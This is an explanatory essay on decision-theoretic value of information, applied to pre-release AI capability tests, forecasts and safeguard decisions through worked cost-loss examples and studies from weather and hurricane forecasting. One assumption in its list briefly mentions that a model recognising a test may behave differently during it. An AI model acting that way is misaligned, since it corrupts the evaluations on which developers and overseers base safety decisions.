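# The value of more accurate forecasts and evaluations for decisions about AI systems

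## What a better forecast is worth to someone who has to decide

In decision theory, the value of a piece of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out with it than without it. Statisticians and economists worked out most of the theory in the mid-twentieth century. Health economists now use it to judge whether another clinical trial is worth running, and meteorologists use it to estimate what a weather forecast is worth. It applies in the same way to artificial intelligence (AI). Companies test their AI systems before release, government institutes test some of them again, and forecasters publish probabilities for what future systems will be able to do. This work costs money and delays products, and a precise answer usually costs more than a rough one. The value of the extra precision depends on what somebody would do differently because of it.

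A forecast here is a stated probability, or range of probabilities, for something not yet known, such as a 20% chance that by the end of next year some AI system will be able to break into a well-defended company network without human help. A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do when someone makes it try. For example, testers might build a copy of such a network and count how often the system gets in. A risk evaluation estimates how likely and how severe the harm from a system is, given its capabilities, users and safeguards. A capability evaluation alone is not enough to establish the risk, because a system that can break into networks poses less risk if its developer blocks most requests to do so. Forecasts and both kinds of evaluation change the probability a decision-maker assigns to an outcome, which may or may not change what she does.

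### The formula

Suppose she must choose one action from several, and how well each turns out depends on a fact she does not know. Without further information she takes the action with the best expected outcome. With it, she waits for the result, revises her probabilities, and takes the best action for that result. Before the result arrives she can already average over the results she might see:

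value of information = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ E[U(a) | s] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

Here *a* is an action, U(a) is how well it turns out, and *s* is a possible result, with probability P(s). The first term is the best she can expect with the information, and the second is the best she can expect without it. If the outcomes are costs, "best" means lowest, and the value is the expected cost without the information minus the expected cost with it.

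With perfect information, a decision-maker knows the true state of affairs before she acts. The value of that information is the most that any forecast or test can be worth to her. Nearly every real test gives imperfect information, which changes her probabilities but leaves some doubt.

If she is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about the average result, the formula can use amounts of money directly. For people who mind risk, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes two measures in use: the increase in expected utility, and the most a person should pay for the information. The example below assumes risk neutrality.

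### A precaution and the loss it prevents

Meteorologists have a simple model of such choices that dates from the early twentieth century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes someone who can take a precaution at cost C against an event that would otherwise cause a loss L. For example, a road authority might have to decide whether to grit the roads before a cold night. If the probability of ice is q, doing nothing costs qL on average, so gritting is worthwhile whenever q is greater than C/L, the decision threshold. Richardson collects estimates of this threshold from earlier studies: 0.125 for winter gritting, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists, and 0.03 for drying raisins. Precautions tend to cost much less than the losses they prevent, so people in these situations should act on fairly small probabilities.

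The model covers more cases than it first appears to. If the precaution prevents only part of the loss, Richardson's threshold becomes the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting can prevent. If the decision-maker is especially averse to large losses, the threshold falls and she acts at a lower probability of loss.

The same calculation works with a dangerous AI capability in place of the ice. A developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its finished model has the capability. Safeguards cost 5, and releasing a dangerous model without them leads to a loss of 100. (The numbers are invented, and the units could be millions of dollars.) The threshold is 5/100, or 5%. The developer's 10% is above it, so a release without safeguards has an expected loss of 10, which is more than the safeguards cost. Without a test to go on, the developer adds the safeguards and pays 5.

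If the developer could learn the truth first, it would pay for safeguards only in the one case in ten where the model is dangerous. Its expected cost would drop to 0.5, so perfect information is worth 4.5, and no forecast can be worth more than that. This maximum depends on the starting probability. It is highest, at 4.75, for a developer that starts at 5%, where the two actions look equally good, and it falls towards zero as the developer approaches certainty in either direction.

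A realistic test makes mistakes of two sorts. Its sensitivity is the share of truly dangerous systems that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Take a test with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate, and imagine a hundred models like this one:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
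| All models | 18 | 82 | 100 |

Half of the 18 flagged models are dangerous, so a flag raises the developer's probability of danger from 0.10 to 0.50. One of the 82 cleared models is dangerous, so a clear result lowers that probability to 0.012. The developer adds safeguards after a flag, because 0.50 is far above the threshold, and omits them after a clear result, because 0.012 is below it. Safeguards for 18 models in a hundred cost an average of 0.9 per model, and the one dangerous model that the test clears adds an expected loss of 1.0. The total is 1.9, compared with 5 without the test. The test is therefore worth 3.1, or about 69% of the value of perfect information.

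All of that gain comes from safeguards the developer no longer buys. Its spending on them falls from 5 to 0.9, while the expected harm rises from nothing to 1.0. Without the test, a developer that started at 3%, below the threshold, would release without safeguards and expect to lose 3. The test would cut its expected harm to 0.3 and raise its spending on safeguards from nothing to about 0.6, so the test would be worth about 2.1. A test can therefore be well worth its price to a developer and still leave other people less protected than if the developer always added safeguards.

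### When one test beats another

The most accurate test is not necessarily the best one for every decision-maker. The statistician David Blackwell proved that one test is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, whatever her probabilities and whatever she stands to lose, only if the second test is a "garbling" of the first. This means that someone could produce the second test's results by adding random noise to the first test's results, without looking at the system again.

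If a clerk copies out the results of the developer's test and gets one in ten wrong at random, the copy is a garbling of the original. Sensitivity falls from 90% to 82%, and the false positive rate rises from 10% to 18%. In the release example, the copy is worth about 2.0 and the original 3.1. The copy is never worth more than the original, whatever the costs and losses.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that a test is always at least as informative as its garblings. The converse is that if one test is at least as informative as another, the second is a garbling of the first. He proved this only for cases with two possible states of the world, which is all the release example needs, and left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with the equivalence for tests with finitely many outcomes, and extends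 it to the rest. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds a third equivalent condition, that every strategy possible with the worse test is also possible with the better one. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves the converse, the more surprising half, by showing that whenever a test is not a garbling of its rival, it does strictly better than the rival for some decision and some starting probability.

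Most pairs of tests are like that. The 1951 paper gives a simple rule for yes/no tests on a yes/no question: one test is better than another for every decision-maker if its positive result raises the probability at least as high and its negative result lowers it at least as far. Suppose a second test catches 99% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones. A clear result from this test leaves a lower probability of danger than one from the developer's test (0.0016 against 0.012), but so does a flag (0.27 against 0.50). Neither test is a garbling of the other, so which is better depends on who is using it. All three developers below start from a 10% chance of danger.

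| Cost of safeguards | Loss | Threshold | Value of the 90%/10% test | Value of the 99%/30% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.05 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.30 | 3.6 | 0 |

The zeros mark tests whose results would not change what the developer does. When the loss is 1,000, the developer adds safeguards whatever the original test shows, because even a clear result leaves too much risk. When safeguards cost 30, a flag from the suspicious test is too weak to justify buying them.

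Richardson found that five-day yes/no forecasts of rain from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts gave users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, but gave no value to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. The centre's probability forecasts for the same event were useful to a much wider range of users, because each could act at their own probability threshold. Similarly, a developer that publishes only whether an AI system passed or failed an evaluation discards information that a regulator with different stakes could have used.

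Summary scores hide these differences between users. For the same set of heavy rain forecasts, Richardson found a Brier skill score of 0.06 and a ROC skill score of 0.65. The Brier skill score equals the value to a population of users spread evenly over all cost-loss ratios, while the ROC skill score is close to the value for the user who gains most. Because heavy rain is rare, the forecasts were useful mainly to users with low cost-loss ratios, which made the first score low and the second high.

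### Why free information cannot hurt

If a test costs nothing, a rational person deciding alone never has reason to refuse it, because she can ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway. In the release example, the developer can add safeguards at a cost of 5 whatever the test shows, so having the test cannot raise the expected cost above 5.

Skyrms gives a short formal proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. He compares the expected value of deciding with and without the information, and observes that the two calculations differ only in the order of two steps. Someone without the information averages each action's value over the possible results and then picks the best action, while someone with it picks the best action for each result and then averages. Deciding with the information therefore never has a lower expected value, and it has a higher one whenever two results call for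 different actions.

The guarantee applies to the expected outcome, calculated before the test result is known. One time in a hundred, the developer's test clears a dangerous model, and the developer loses 100 when it would otherwise have lost 5. It should still want the test, because the gains across the other cases outweigh that loss.

Philosophers usually credit the result to I. J. Good, who published the proof in 1967. Skyrms finds a form of it in Leonard Savage's 1954 work and an earlier sketch in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s and never published. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, adds a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Skyrms also shows that the result holds beyond the textbook case, in which the person learns a fact with certainty. A vague impression is enough if she trusts the process that will change her mind, which means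 that her probability now must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold afterwards. The developer meets that condition, since 18% of 0.50 plus 82% of 0.012 is about 0.10.

The result has other requirements that are easier to overlook. The person must be sure that she will revise her probabilities correctly and then act on them. She must also judge actions by what they cause. The result fails in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which judges an action by whether it is good or bad news about the world. Finally, the test must not change what it tests. Skyrms illustrates this with a film scene in which Costello, whose job is to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is dry.

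For decisions about AI systems the argument comes down to five assumptions, which the later sections examine.

1. The decision-maker is free to act on the result. If the launch date is immovable and the safeguards take three months to build, the 3.1 disappears, however good the test.

2. She knows the test's error rates. Suppose the true sensitivity is 50% and the developer believes it is 90%. It will skip safeguards after a clear result, at an expected cost of 5.7, which is worse than having no test at all. A developer that knew the true figure would add safeguards in every case and pay 5. Admitting ignorance does not fully restore the guarantee either: *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not carry over to people who hold ranges of probabilities, given the plausible existing rules for deciding with them.

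3. She can state the losses, and they are the right ones. A developer that bears only 20 of the 100 has a threshold of 0.25, and at a 10% chance of danger it will release the untested model without safeguards. Richardson points out that the losses need not be in money. But she does have to say how much worse one outcome is than another, which is hard for harms that have never happened.

4. Nobody chose the inputs against her. Ice does not form on a particular road because the forecast is weak there. People who want to misuse an AI system do look for the requests that it or its safeguards handle badly, and error rates measured on ordinary requests may then be far too favourable.

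5. The tested party cannot influence the test. A developer that evaluates its own product has a stake in the answer, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. In such cases even free information can leave its user worse off.

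## How tightly a decision is tied to a forecast

The developer's test in the release example is worth 3.1 only if the developer acts on every result. Decision coupling is how reliably and directly an action changes when a forecast or test result changes. Coupling can fail because no possible result would change the best action, because nobody who sees the result has the authority and time to act on it, or because the people who could act on it do something else.

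### Whether any result could change the decision

Before paying for a test, a developer can check whether the result could change its decision. In the release example, a flag leaves the probability of danger above the 5% threshold and the absence of a flag lowers it below 5%, so the right action depends on the result.

Suppose instead that the developer starts with a 50% probability that its model is dangerous, perhaps because its previous model nearly had the capability. Of a hundred such models, the test clears 5 dangerous ones and 45 harmless ones. A cleared model still has a 10% chance of being dangerous, which is above the threshold. The developer adds safeguards whatever the result, so the test has no value to it, even though the error rates are unchanged.

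The test is also worth nothing if safeguards are expensive enough. If they cost 60, the threshold is 60%, and a developer that starts with a probability of 10% releases without them. A flag raises that probability to only 50%, so the developer still releases without them.

With these error rates, if safeguards cost 5 and the loss is 100, the test can change the decision only for a developer whose initial probability estimate is between about 0.6% and 32%. For a developer that starts at 10% and faces the same loss, the test can change the decision only if safeguards cost between about 1.2 and 50.

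Two tests that are worthless separately can be valuable together. The developer that starts at 50% could run a second test with the same error rates as the first and independent mistakes. If both results were clear, its probability would fall to 1.2%, and it could omit the safeguards. Both results are clear for 41% of models, and the pair of tests is worth about 1.55. The pair is worth nothing if the second test makes the same mistakes as the first.

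### Whether anyone can act, and whether they do

The developer's test is worth nothing if its results arrive too late for the developer to build safeguards before a fixed launch date, so a less accurate test that finishes earlier can be the better choice. For example, a test that catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones is worth 0.75 if its results arrive in time.

How much authority a forecast has over a decision depends partly on how the organisation using it is set up. A chapter on forecasting from Purdue University lists what an organisation has to settle before it can use forecasts responsibly, including who owns the forecast, which thresholds trigger action and how to handle disagreement. AI developers try to settle such questions in advance through safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie evaluation results to safeguards, release or further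 training.

Even people with the time and authority to act on a result may not follow it. Suppose the developer gets test results in time for half of its releases, the results reach someone able to act on them in four-fifths of those cases, and that person follows them half the time. The developer then acts on the results for one release in five. For the others it adds safeguards, as it would have without a test, so the value of the test falls from 3.1 to 0.62.

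At that rate of use, better accuracy adds little value. If the developer acted on a perfect test one time in five, the test would be worth 0.9. The developer could get the same value from its existing test by acting on 29% of the results instead of 20%. This arithmetic underlies the complaint, made for instance in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, that forecasters look for decisions to improve only after making their forecasts.

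The figure of 0.62 applies when a developer that ignores the test adds safeguards by default. A developer that accepts every clear result but overrides some flags to protect a launch date can end up worse off than without the test. Each override saves the 5 that safeguards cost but creates a 50% chance of losing 100. If the developer overrides more than about 38% of flags, its expected cost is above 5, and it would do better to cancel the test and always add safeguards.

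People can also rely heavily on a forecast that is no good. *Valuing predictability* (Millner and Heyen, 2017) retells a story from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who worked as a military weather forecaster in the Second World War. Statisticians in his unit found that its month-ahead forecasts did no better than chance, and the forecasters asked to stop making them. As Arrow remembered it, they were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them for planning. Tying a decision tightly to a test result also gives people a reason to game the test.

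### Why a good score can go with a useless forecast

The simplest accuracy score is the share of correct answers. The developer's 90%/10% test classifies 90 out of 100 models correctly. A test that clears every model gets the same score, because 90 of the 100 are harmless, but it is worth nothing to the developer. The 99%/30% test from the previous section classifies only 73 correctly, yet it is worth as much to the developer as the 90%/10% test.

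Counting correct answers treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that this amounts to assuming a decision threshold of 0.5. They also used a language model to classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. At two of the three, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes/no classifiers reported the share of correct answers. Fewer than 15% reported a Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes.

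The Brier score is an improvement because it covers every threshold. A short calculation shows how, and explains Richardson's finding about the related skill score. If the loss is 1, a precaution that costs *t* has a threshold of *t*. Compared with someone who knew the outcome in advance, a decision-maker is worse off by *t* after a false alarm, because she didn't need the precaution, and by 1 − *t* after a miss, because she lost 1 when she could have spent *t*.

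Suppose the forecast is *q*. Everyone with a threshold below *q* takes the precaution, and everyone else does not. If the event does not happen, the people below *q* have each wasted their *t*. If it does happen, the people at or above *q* have each lost 1 − *t*. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling gives:

no event: 2 ∫₀^q t dt = q²

event: 2 ∫_q^1 (1 − t) dt = (1 − q)²

The Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes, is twice the average loss over all thresholds when every threshold counts equally. Flores and colleagues, who trace this result to work by Shuford and others in 1966, state it without the factor of two. Leaving it out doesn't change which forecast scores better.

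Nobody faces all these decisions at once. The Brier score gives a tenth of its total weight to thresholds below 0.10, although the release example and many of the precautions in Richardson's examples have thresholds in that range. Two forecasters can therefore have the same score even though one is worth much more to the developer. In the table below, two such forecasters give probabilities of danger for the same hundred models, ten of which are dangerous.

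| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower forecast | 0% for 50 models, none dangerous | 6.7% for 90 models, 6 dangerous |
| Higher forecast | 20% for 50 models, 10 dangerous | 40% for 10 models, 4 dangerous |
| Brier score | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Value if safeguards cost 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Value if safeguards cost 30 | 0 | 1.0 |

Both forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often models turn out to be dangerous. For example, a fifth of the models that A puts at 20% are dangerous. Both also beat, by the same margin, a forecaster who says 10% for every model and scores 0.09. But A is good at recognising harmless models, while B is good at identifying the most dangerous ones. If the threshold for using safeguards is 0.05, the developer can skip them for half the models using A's forecasts, but for none using B's, because even B's lower forecast is above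 the threshold. If the threshold is 0.30, only B's forecasts are ever high enough for the developer to use safeguards.

Other scores weight the thresholds differently. A proper scoring rule is one that gives forecasters their best average score when they state what they believe. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) sets out Mark Schervish's 1989 theorem that nearly every such rule for yes/no events is a weighted average of the losses at different thresholds. The logarithmic score gives a threshold of 0.05 about five times the weight of one at 0.5. This makes it more sensitive to decisions about minor precautions against large losses, but it still averages over decisions the user may never face.

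Tammet and colleagues also simulated a system that combines two reports on whether an answer is faulty, then either sends the answer to a human reviewer or releases it. When a review cost half as much as releasing a faulty answer, the choice among four ways of combining the reports made no difference to the decisions or the expense. When a review cost a fifth as much, the choice did matter. The avoidable expense per answer, measured against perfect foresight, was 0.165 with the best method and 0.182 with a mismatched one.

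A model with a worse overall score can even lead to better decisions. Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict breast cancer, which doctors use to decide whether to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen. The recommended risk thresholds for offering it range from 1.66% to 3%. One model, trained with a 2% threshold in mind, had a Brier score of 0.0415, much worse than the 0.0263 of the other three. But across only the recommended thresholds, its average loss was about 18% lower than theirs. Moderate changes to the range did not alter the ranking. This is one dataset, and the method requires someone to specify which thresholds are plausible, but a developer that has worked out the cost of its safeguards has already done most of that work.

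If a forecast has many users, publishing the loss at each threshold is more informative than publishing one average, because each user can look up the loss at their own threshold. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes a graph of these losses, called a Brier curve because the area under it is the Brier score.

### Weather models that change places

Weather forecasting is one way to test whether these differences matter outside constructed examples. In *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) compared the European Centre's operational system, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere, with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model trained on past weather. For each day of 2021, they took 50 forecasts from each system, covering up to 15 days ahead on a grid with points 1.5 degrees apart. They then calculated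 what a decision-maker who trusted the forecasts would have done in three tasks.

In the frost task, a farmer decides whether to protect a crop that dies below a certain temperature. Protecting it needlessly and failing to protect it each carry a cost, and Raeth and Ludwig varied the fatal temperature and the relative size of the two costs. A second task had the same design but involved protecting people from heat. In the third, the operator of an offshore wind farm either promises to deliver a share of the farm's capacity, in steps of 10%, or shuts the turbines off. The operator pays a penalty for delivering less than promised.

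The systems had similar scores on the usual statistical measure for temperature forecasts, with ArchesWeatherGen slightly behind at seven and ten days. In the frost task, ArchesWeatherGen did better for crops that die only at low temperatures, but this advantage shrank or reversed for crops that die at milder ones. In the heat task, it tended to do better at the highest temperatures, more so around the Mediterranean than in central Europe. Its wind speed forecasts scored slightly worse one day ahead, the lead time that matters most for selling wind power, but led to slightly lower costs.

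In the heat task, when the critical temperature was 36 °C, many places in central Europe never became hot enough for either system's forecast to justify protection. Both systems therefore led to the same action and the same cost there, however much their forecasts differed.

The study is weaker evidence about what users pay than about how the systems rank. Its main measure is the gap between the cost a user expects based on a forecast and the cost they actually pay. A forecast can do well on this measure and still lead to expensive decisions, as when the wind operator shuts the turbines off and pays a small, fully predictable cost. The costs users paid showed a similar pattern in the frost and heat tasks, though it was weaker for heat. Raeth and Ludwig found no existing cost functions for such tasks, so they invented their own. They also checked the two systems against different records of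 the actual weather, which may explain some of the differences between the systems.

### How far ahead accuracy is useful

The value of a forecast also depends on whether its user can change plans later. Millner and Heyen model a planner whose best plan shifts from one period to the next. In each period she loses half the squared distance between her plan and the best one, plus α/2 times the square of any change she makes to the plan. When α is low, changing the plan adds little to her loss. Each period she also receives new forecasts of all future periods, and the accuracy of forecasts one period ahead, two periods ahead and so on can vary independently.

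If a decision-maker can change her plan without difficulty, she sets it to suit the current period and deals with the next one when it comes. If changes are difficult, sudden ones are the hardest, so she starts moving early towards the plan she expects to need later. To do that, she needs to know something about the more distant future.

For small improvements in accuracy, Millner and Heyen derive a formula for the value of accuracy *m* periods ahead relative to accuracy one period ahead. If she starts out equally uncertain about every future period, it is:

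R(m) = β^(m−1) · (1 − (a²β)^m) / (1 − a²β)

Here β is her discount factor, the weight she gives to the next period relative to this one. The number *a* is the weight her existing plan gets in her new one, which rises from 0 towards 1 as adjustment becomes more expensive. With a discount factor of 0.97, the formula gives these values:

| Periods ahead | Adjustment is free (α = 0) | Adjustment is expensive (α = 4) |
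|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

When adjusting a plan carries no penalty, accuracy about the next period is the most valuable. When α is 4, a planner who follows less than 10% of the variation in the best plan gains most from accuracy four periods ahead, and gains more from accuracy ten periods ahead than from accuracy about the next period. So the usual preference for short-range accuracy can reverse, though the most useful range is often still fairly short.

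The formula overstates the value of long-range forecasts when forecasts are substantially accurate. A good forecast for next week reduces the value of last month's forecast for the same week, because the planner will have the newer one before she has to commit fully. Millner and Heyen calculated how a planner with a fixed total amount of accuracy would divide it among shorter- and longer-range forecasts. For a wide range of adjustment costs, she would put very little of it into forecasts more than ten periods ahead.

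Forecasts of the paths of Atlantic hurricanes improved at every range between 1970 and 2015, and errors fell most at the longest ranges. When the model was applied to these forecasts, the smaller short-range improvements accounted for most of the gain in value for planners who can adjust fairly cheaply. Even for inflexible planners, improvements beyond 96 hours contributed less than 15% of the gain. These results come from the model, and nobody measured what emergency planners saved.

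*Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), an article from the American Economic Association, gives farmers as an example of people who need long-range forecasts, because they cannot change crops once they have planted. AI developers make some choices that they can revise later and some that they cannot. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards after release if a new test turns out badly, so it can make good use of frequent, short-range evidence. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy), it cannot take them back, and evidence that arrives afterwards is much less useful.

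Two of the model's assumptions limit how far it applies to decisions about AI. The first is that a plan that is off by a given amount does the same damage in every state of the world, which rules out a state that is much more dangerous than the rest. The second is that the planner can't influence what she is forecasting. Millner and Heyen say their conclusions therefore fit individuals and firms better than large actors whose choices change the uncertainties they face, and the largest AI developers may be such actors.

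### When other people's decisions depend on yours

When one unit of an organisation responds to better predictions, its decisions also become harder for other units to anticipate. *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) analyses this using the example of a retailer where one manager decides what to recommend to a customer and another decides what to stock. Both managers want the whole firm to do well.

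Suppose the most popular product is the right recommendation 60% of the time. A right recommendation is worth 4 to the firm, and having the recommended product in stock is worth 6. These numbers are invented to illustrate a general model. Without predictions, the first manager always recommends the popular product and the second always stocks it, so the firm's expected payoff is 0.6 × 4 + 6 = 8.4.

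If the first manager gets an AI system that perfectly predicts what each customer wants, and the second manager remains uninformed, every recommendation is right. But the second manager still does best to stock the popular product, which is now recommended only 60% of the time. The firm's expected return falls by 0.8, to 4 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6. In general, the return changes by the probability that the usual choice is wrong, multiplied by the value of being right minus the value of being coordinated. The prediction therefore helps only if being right is worth more than being coordinated.

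This is consistent with the result that free information cannot hurt, which concerned a person deciding alone. In the model, the first manager would in any case ignore the prediction, because both managers care about the firm's total return, so the prediction would be worth nothing. A manager whose bonus depended only on the quality of recommendations would follow the prediction, and the firm would lose the 0.8.

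The outcome changes if the first manager can tell the second whenever the recommendation will not be the popular product, with each message costing 0.5. The table also shows a firm that earns 12 if the recommendation is right and in stock, and nothing otherwise.

| Expected return | No prediction | Prediction, not shared | Prediction, shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decision has value of its own | 8.4 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
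| Only joint success has value | 7.2 | 7.2 | 11.8 |

The firm in the second row gets nothing from a prediction that only one manager has, and gains the most when both managers have it. Agrawal and colleagues suggest Stitch Fix as an example, since it ships clothes that customers have not chosen and earns little from returned parcels. They conclude that firms with closely connected decisions have the most to gain from AI predictions, but only if they also change how their units communicate. The paper is purely theoretical, and its retail cases only illustrate its argument.

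The release example has the same structure once a second team is involved. Suppose a support team must prepare differently for a model with safeguards, because customers will complain about blocked requests. If the developer always adds safeguards, the team is always ready. If the developer adds them only when its test flags a model, only 18% of models have safeguards, and the team prepares for a model without them. If the developer loses 20 each time a model is flagged and the team is unprepared, it loses 3.6 on average, more than the 3.1 it gains from the test. If it tells the team about each flag early enough, it keeps the 3.1, minus whatever it loses by sending the message.

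## How the value changes as accuracy rises

Suppose the developer can act on its test results in time, and the team that built the test offers to improve it for a price. Whether the offer is worth taking depends on how accurate the test already is. Each extra unit of most goods is worth less than the one before, but when information has low accuracy, the first improvements may be worth nothing and later ones a great deal.

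### A test that is worthless until it is good enough

Suppose the false positive rate stays at 10% while the sensitivity varies. At a sensitivity of 10%, the test flags dangerous and harmless models equally often, so its results are uninformative. At 50%, a flag raises the probability of danger, and a clear result lowers it from 10% to 5.8%. That is still above the 5% threshold, so the test is worth nothing. The sensitivity must exceed about 57% for a clear result to bring the probability below 5%.

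Above that point, the developer pays for safeguards on the flagged models and accepts the risk from the cleared ones. If the sensitivity is *s*, the safeguards cost 5 × (0.1s + 0.09) on average and the missed models cost 10 × (1 − s). Subtracting both from the 5 that the developer would otherwise spend gives:

value of the test = 9.5s − 5.45

This gives 0.25 at a sensitivity of 60%, 3.1 at 90% and 4.05 at 100%. Each extra percentage point of sensitivity adds 0.095, whether from 60% to 61% or from 98% to 99%. The developer has to eliminate false positives to get from 4.05 to 4.5, the value of perfect information. Each percentage point cut from the false positive rate adds 0.045, about half as much as a point of sensitivity. Harmless models are nine times as common as dangerous ones, but sparing a harmless model saves only 5, while catching a dangerous one saves 95.

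As accuracy rises, the value is flat at first and then rises in a straight line, without diminishing returns. Diminishing returns appear when value is plotted against effort. For example, if each round of work on the test takes the same effort and halves the share of dangerous models it misses, then on the rising part of the line each round adds half as much value as the one before.

| Dangerous models missed | Value of the test | Gain from the latest halving |
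|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | – |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 2.15 | 1.90 |
| 10% | 3.10 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 3.58 | 0.475 |
| 2.5% | 3.81 | 0.24 |

Once the test is accurate enough to have its full effect, each halving is worth half as much as the one before, because it catches half as many additional models. But the second halving in the table is worth more than seven times as much as the first. If a round costs 0.4, a developer that pays for one round and then checks whether it was worthwhile will conclude that it lost money, even though paying for four rounds would have produced a net gain of almost 2.

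The length of the flat stretch depends on the starting probability. A developer that starts at 3% would release without safeguards by default, so it gains from the test only once the test's sensitivity passes 17%. A developer that starts at exactly 5% has no flat stretch, because the two actions look equally good to it and any sensitivity above 10% is useful.

### How small amounts of information lose their value

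The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that this pattern is common. The first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero, as Chade and Schlee summarise the result in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (2000). Free information never harms a person deciding alone, so if a larger amount is useful, the marginal value must rise somewhere in between.

Radner and Stiglitz assumed finitely many states of the world and finitely many possible signals. Their model uses a table of the probability of each signal in each state, and a single number, the amount of information, determines the entries. When that number is zero, the signals are unrelated to the state. Their main condition is that the entries change smoothly as the number rises from zero. The test in the release example meets this condition because its sensitivity can rise gradually from 10%.

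This result implies that people buying information will not buy small quantities, and that their demand can jump as the price falls. In the table above, a developer that starts with a test missing 80% of dangerous models buys no improvement if each halving of that share costs 1.10. If the price drops to 1.05, it buys two halvings at once, because one alone would be worth less than it costs. Chade and Schlee add that people will tend to specialise in producing information, and that economic models in which people learn by experimenting become much harder to solve.

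A small amount of accuracy is also worth little when the decision-maker can adjust her action by any amount, although its value is then not exactly zero. For example, a road authority might choose how much salt to spread, where the best amount rises steadily with the probability of ice and the authority's loss grows with the square of the distance from that amount. If a forecast moves the authority's probability of ice up or down by a small amount δ, adjusting the salt reduces its expected loss by an amount proportional to δ². Doubling a small δ therefore quadruples the gain, so the first small increase in δ adds only a third as much value as the next increase of the same size.

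In this example, the marginal value of information also depends on the unit of measurement: it starts at zero if the amount of information is δ, but is constant if the amount is δ². Radner and Stiglitz acknowledged that their result depends on how one measures information. Chade and Schlee examined the more usual setting with infinitely many states or signals and concluded that the assumptions behind the result are "fairly strong". Some of the assumptions are technical, but for most of them Chade and Schlee give examples in which the result fails without the assumption.

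Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, goes further and argues that returns never increase under a natural measure of information. He measures information by how far it is expected to move the decision-maker's probabilities, using any of a family of measures that includes the reduction in Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Many tests can contain the same amount of information, and he assumes the decision-maker gets the one that best suits her decision. The first small amount of information then always has a positive marginal value. If she has only two sensible actions, as in the release example, each further unit is worth strictly less than the one before.

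His proof relies on mixing tests at random. Someone limited to half the information in a good test can toss a coin and run the whole test only if it lands heads. On average, this gives her half the information and half the value, so the most value she can get from half the information must be at least half of what she could get from all of it.

In the release example, the test with 50% sensitivity reduces the developer's uncertainty by about 0.062 bits per model and is worth nothing. The test with 90% sensitivity reduces it by about 0.211 bits and is worth 3.1. If the developer ran the better test on a randomly chosen 29% of its models and added safeguards to the rest, the average reduction would also be about 0.062 bits per model, but the value would be about 0.9.

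Whitmeyer also considers the opposite case, in which the decision-maker receives the least useful test that contains a given amount of information. Small amounts of information are then worth nothing for almost every starting probability, because the worst test spreads the information so thinly that no result changes the decision. The theorems are therefore consistent with each other in the release example, but they concern different questions. The flat stretch exists if a limited budget forces the developer to test every model superficially, but much of it disappears if the developer can test some models thoroughly and treat the others as untested.

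### What better hurricane forecasts saved

Hurricane forecasts are well past any range where more accuracy adds little value, and researchers can compare forecast errors with the damage that followed. *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024), a working paper revised in February 2026, covers all 31 hurricanes that hit the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. For each storm, Molina and Rudik rebuilt the official forecast from 1,000 simulated tracks and wind speeds, which gave them a predicted wind speed for each county and a measure of its uncertainty. They averaged the forecasts made one, two and three days before landfall.

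Counties with a forecast wind speed above 30 metres per second received about $36 million more in federal money for emergency protection than counties with a forecast below 5, which is evidence that people act on the forecasts. Among counties that experienced similar winds and rain, damage was over $220 million higher where the forecast was 8 to 10 metres per second too low than where it was roughly right. Forecasts that were too high did not increase damage, though they may have led people to pay for protection they didn't need.

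The harder problem was to put a value on accuracy without knowing what everyone spent on sandbags, shutters and evacuation. Molina and Rudik assume that people know how reliable the forecast is and choose the protection that minimises their total expected cost. At that point, a little more protection costs about as much as it saves, so small changes in spending on it cancel out. If forecast errors also follow a normal distribution, the marginal value of a more precise forecast is:

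marginal value = 2σβ₂

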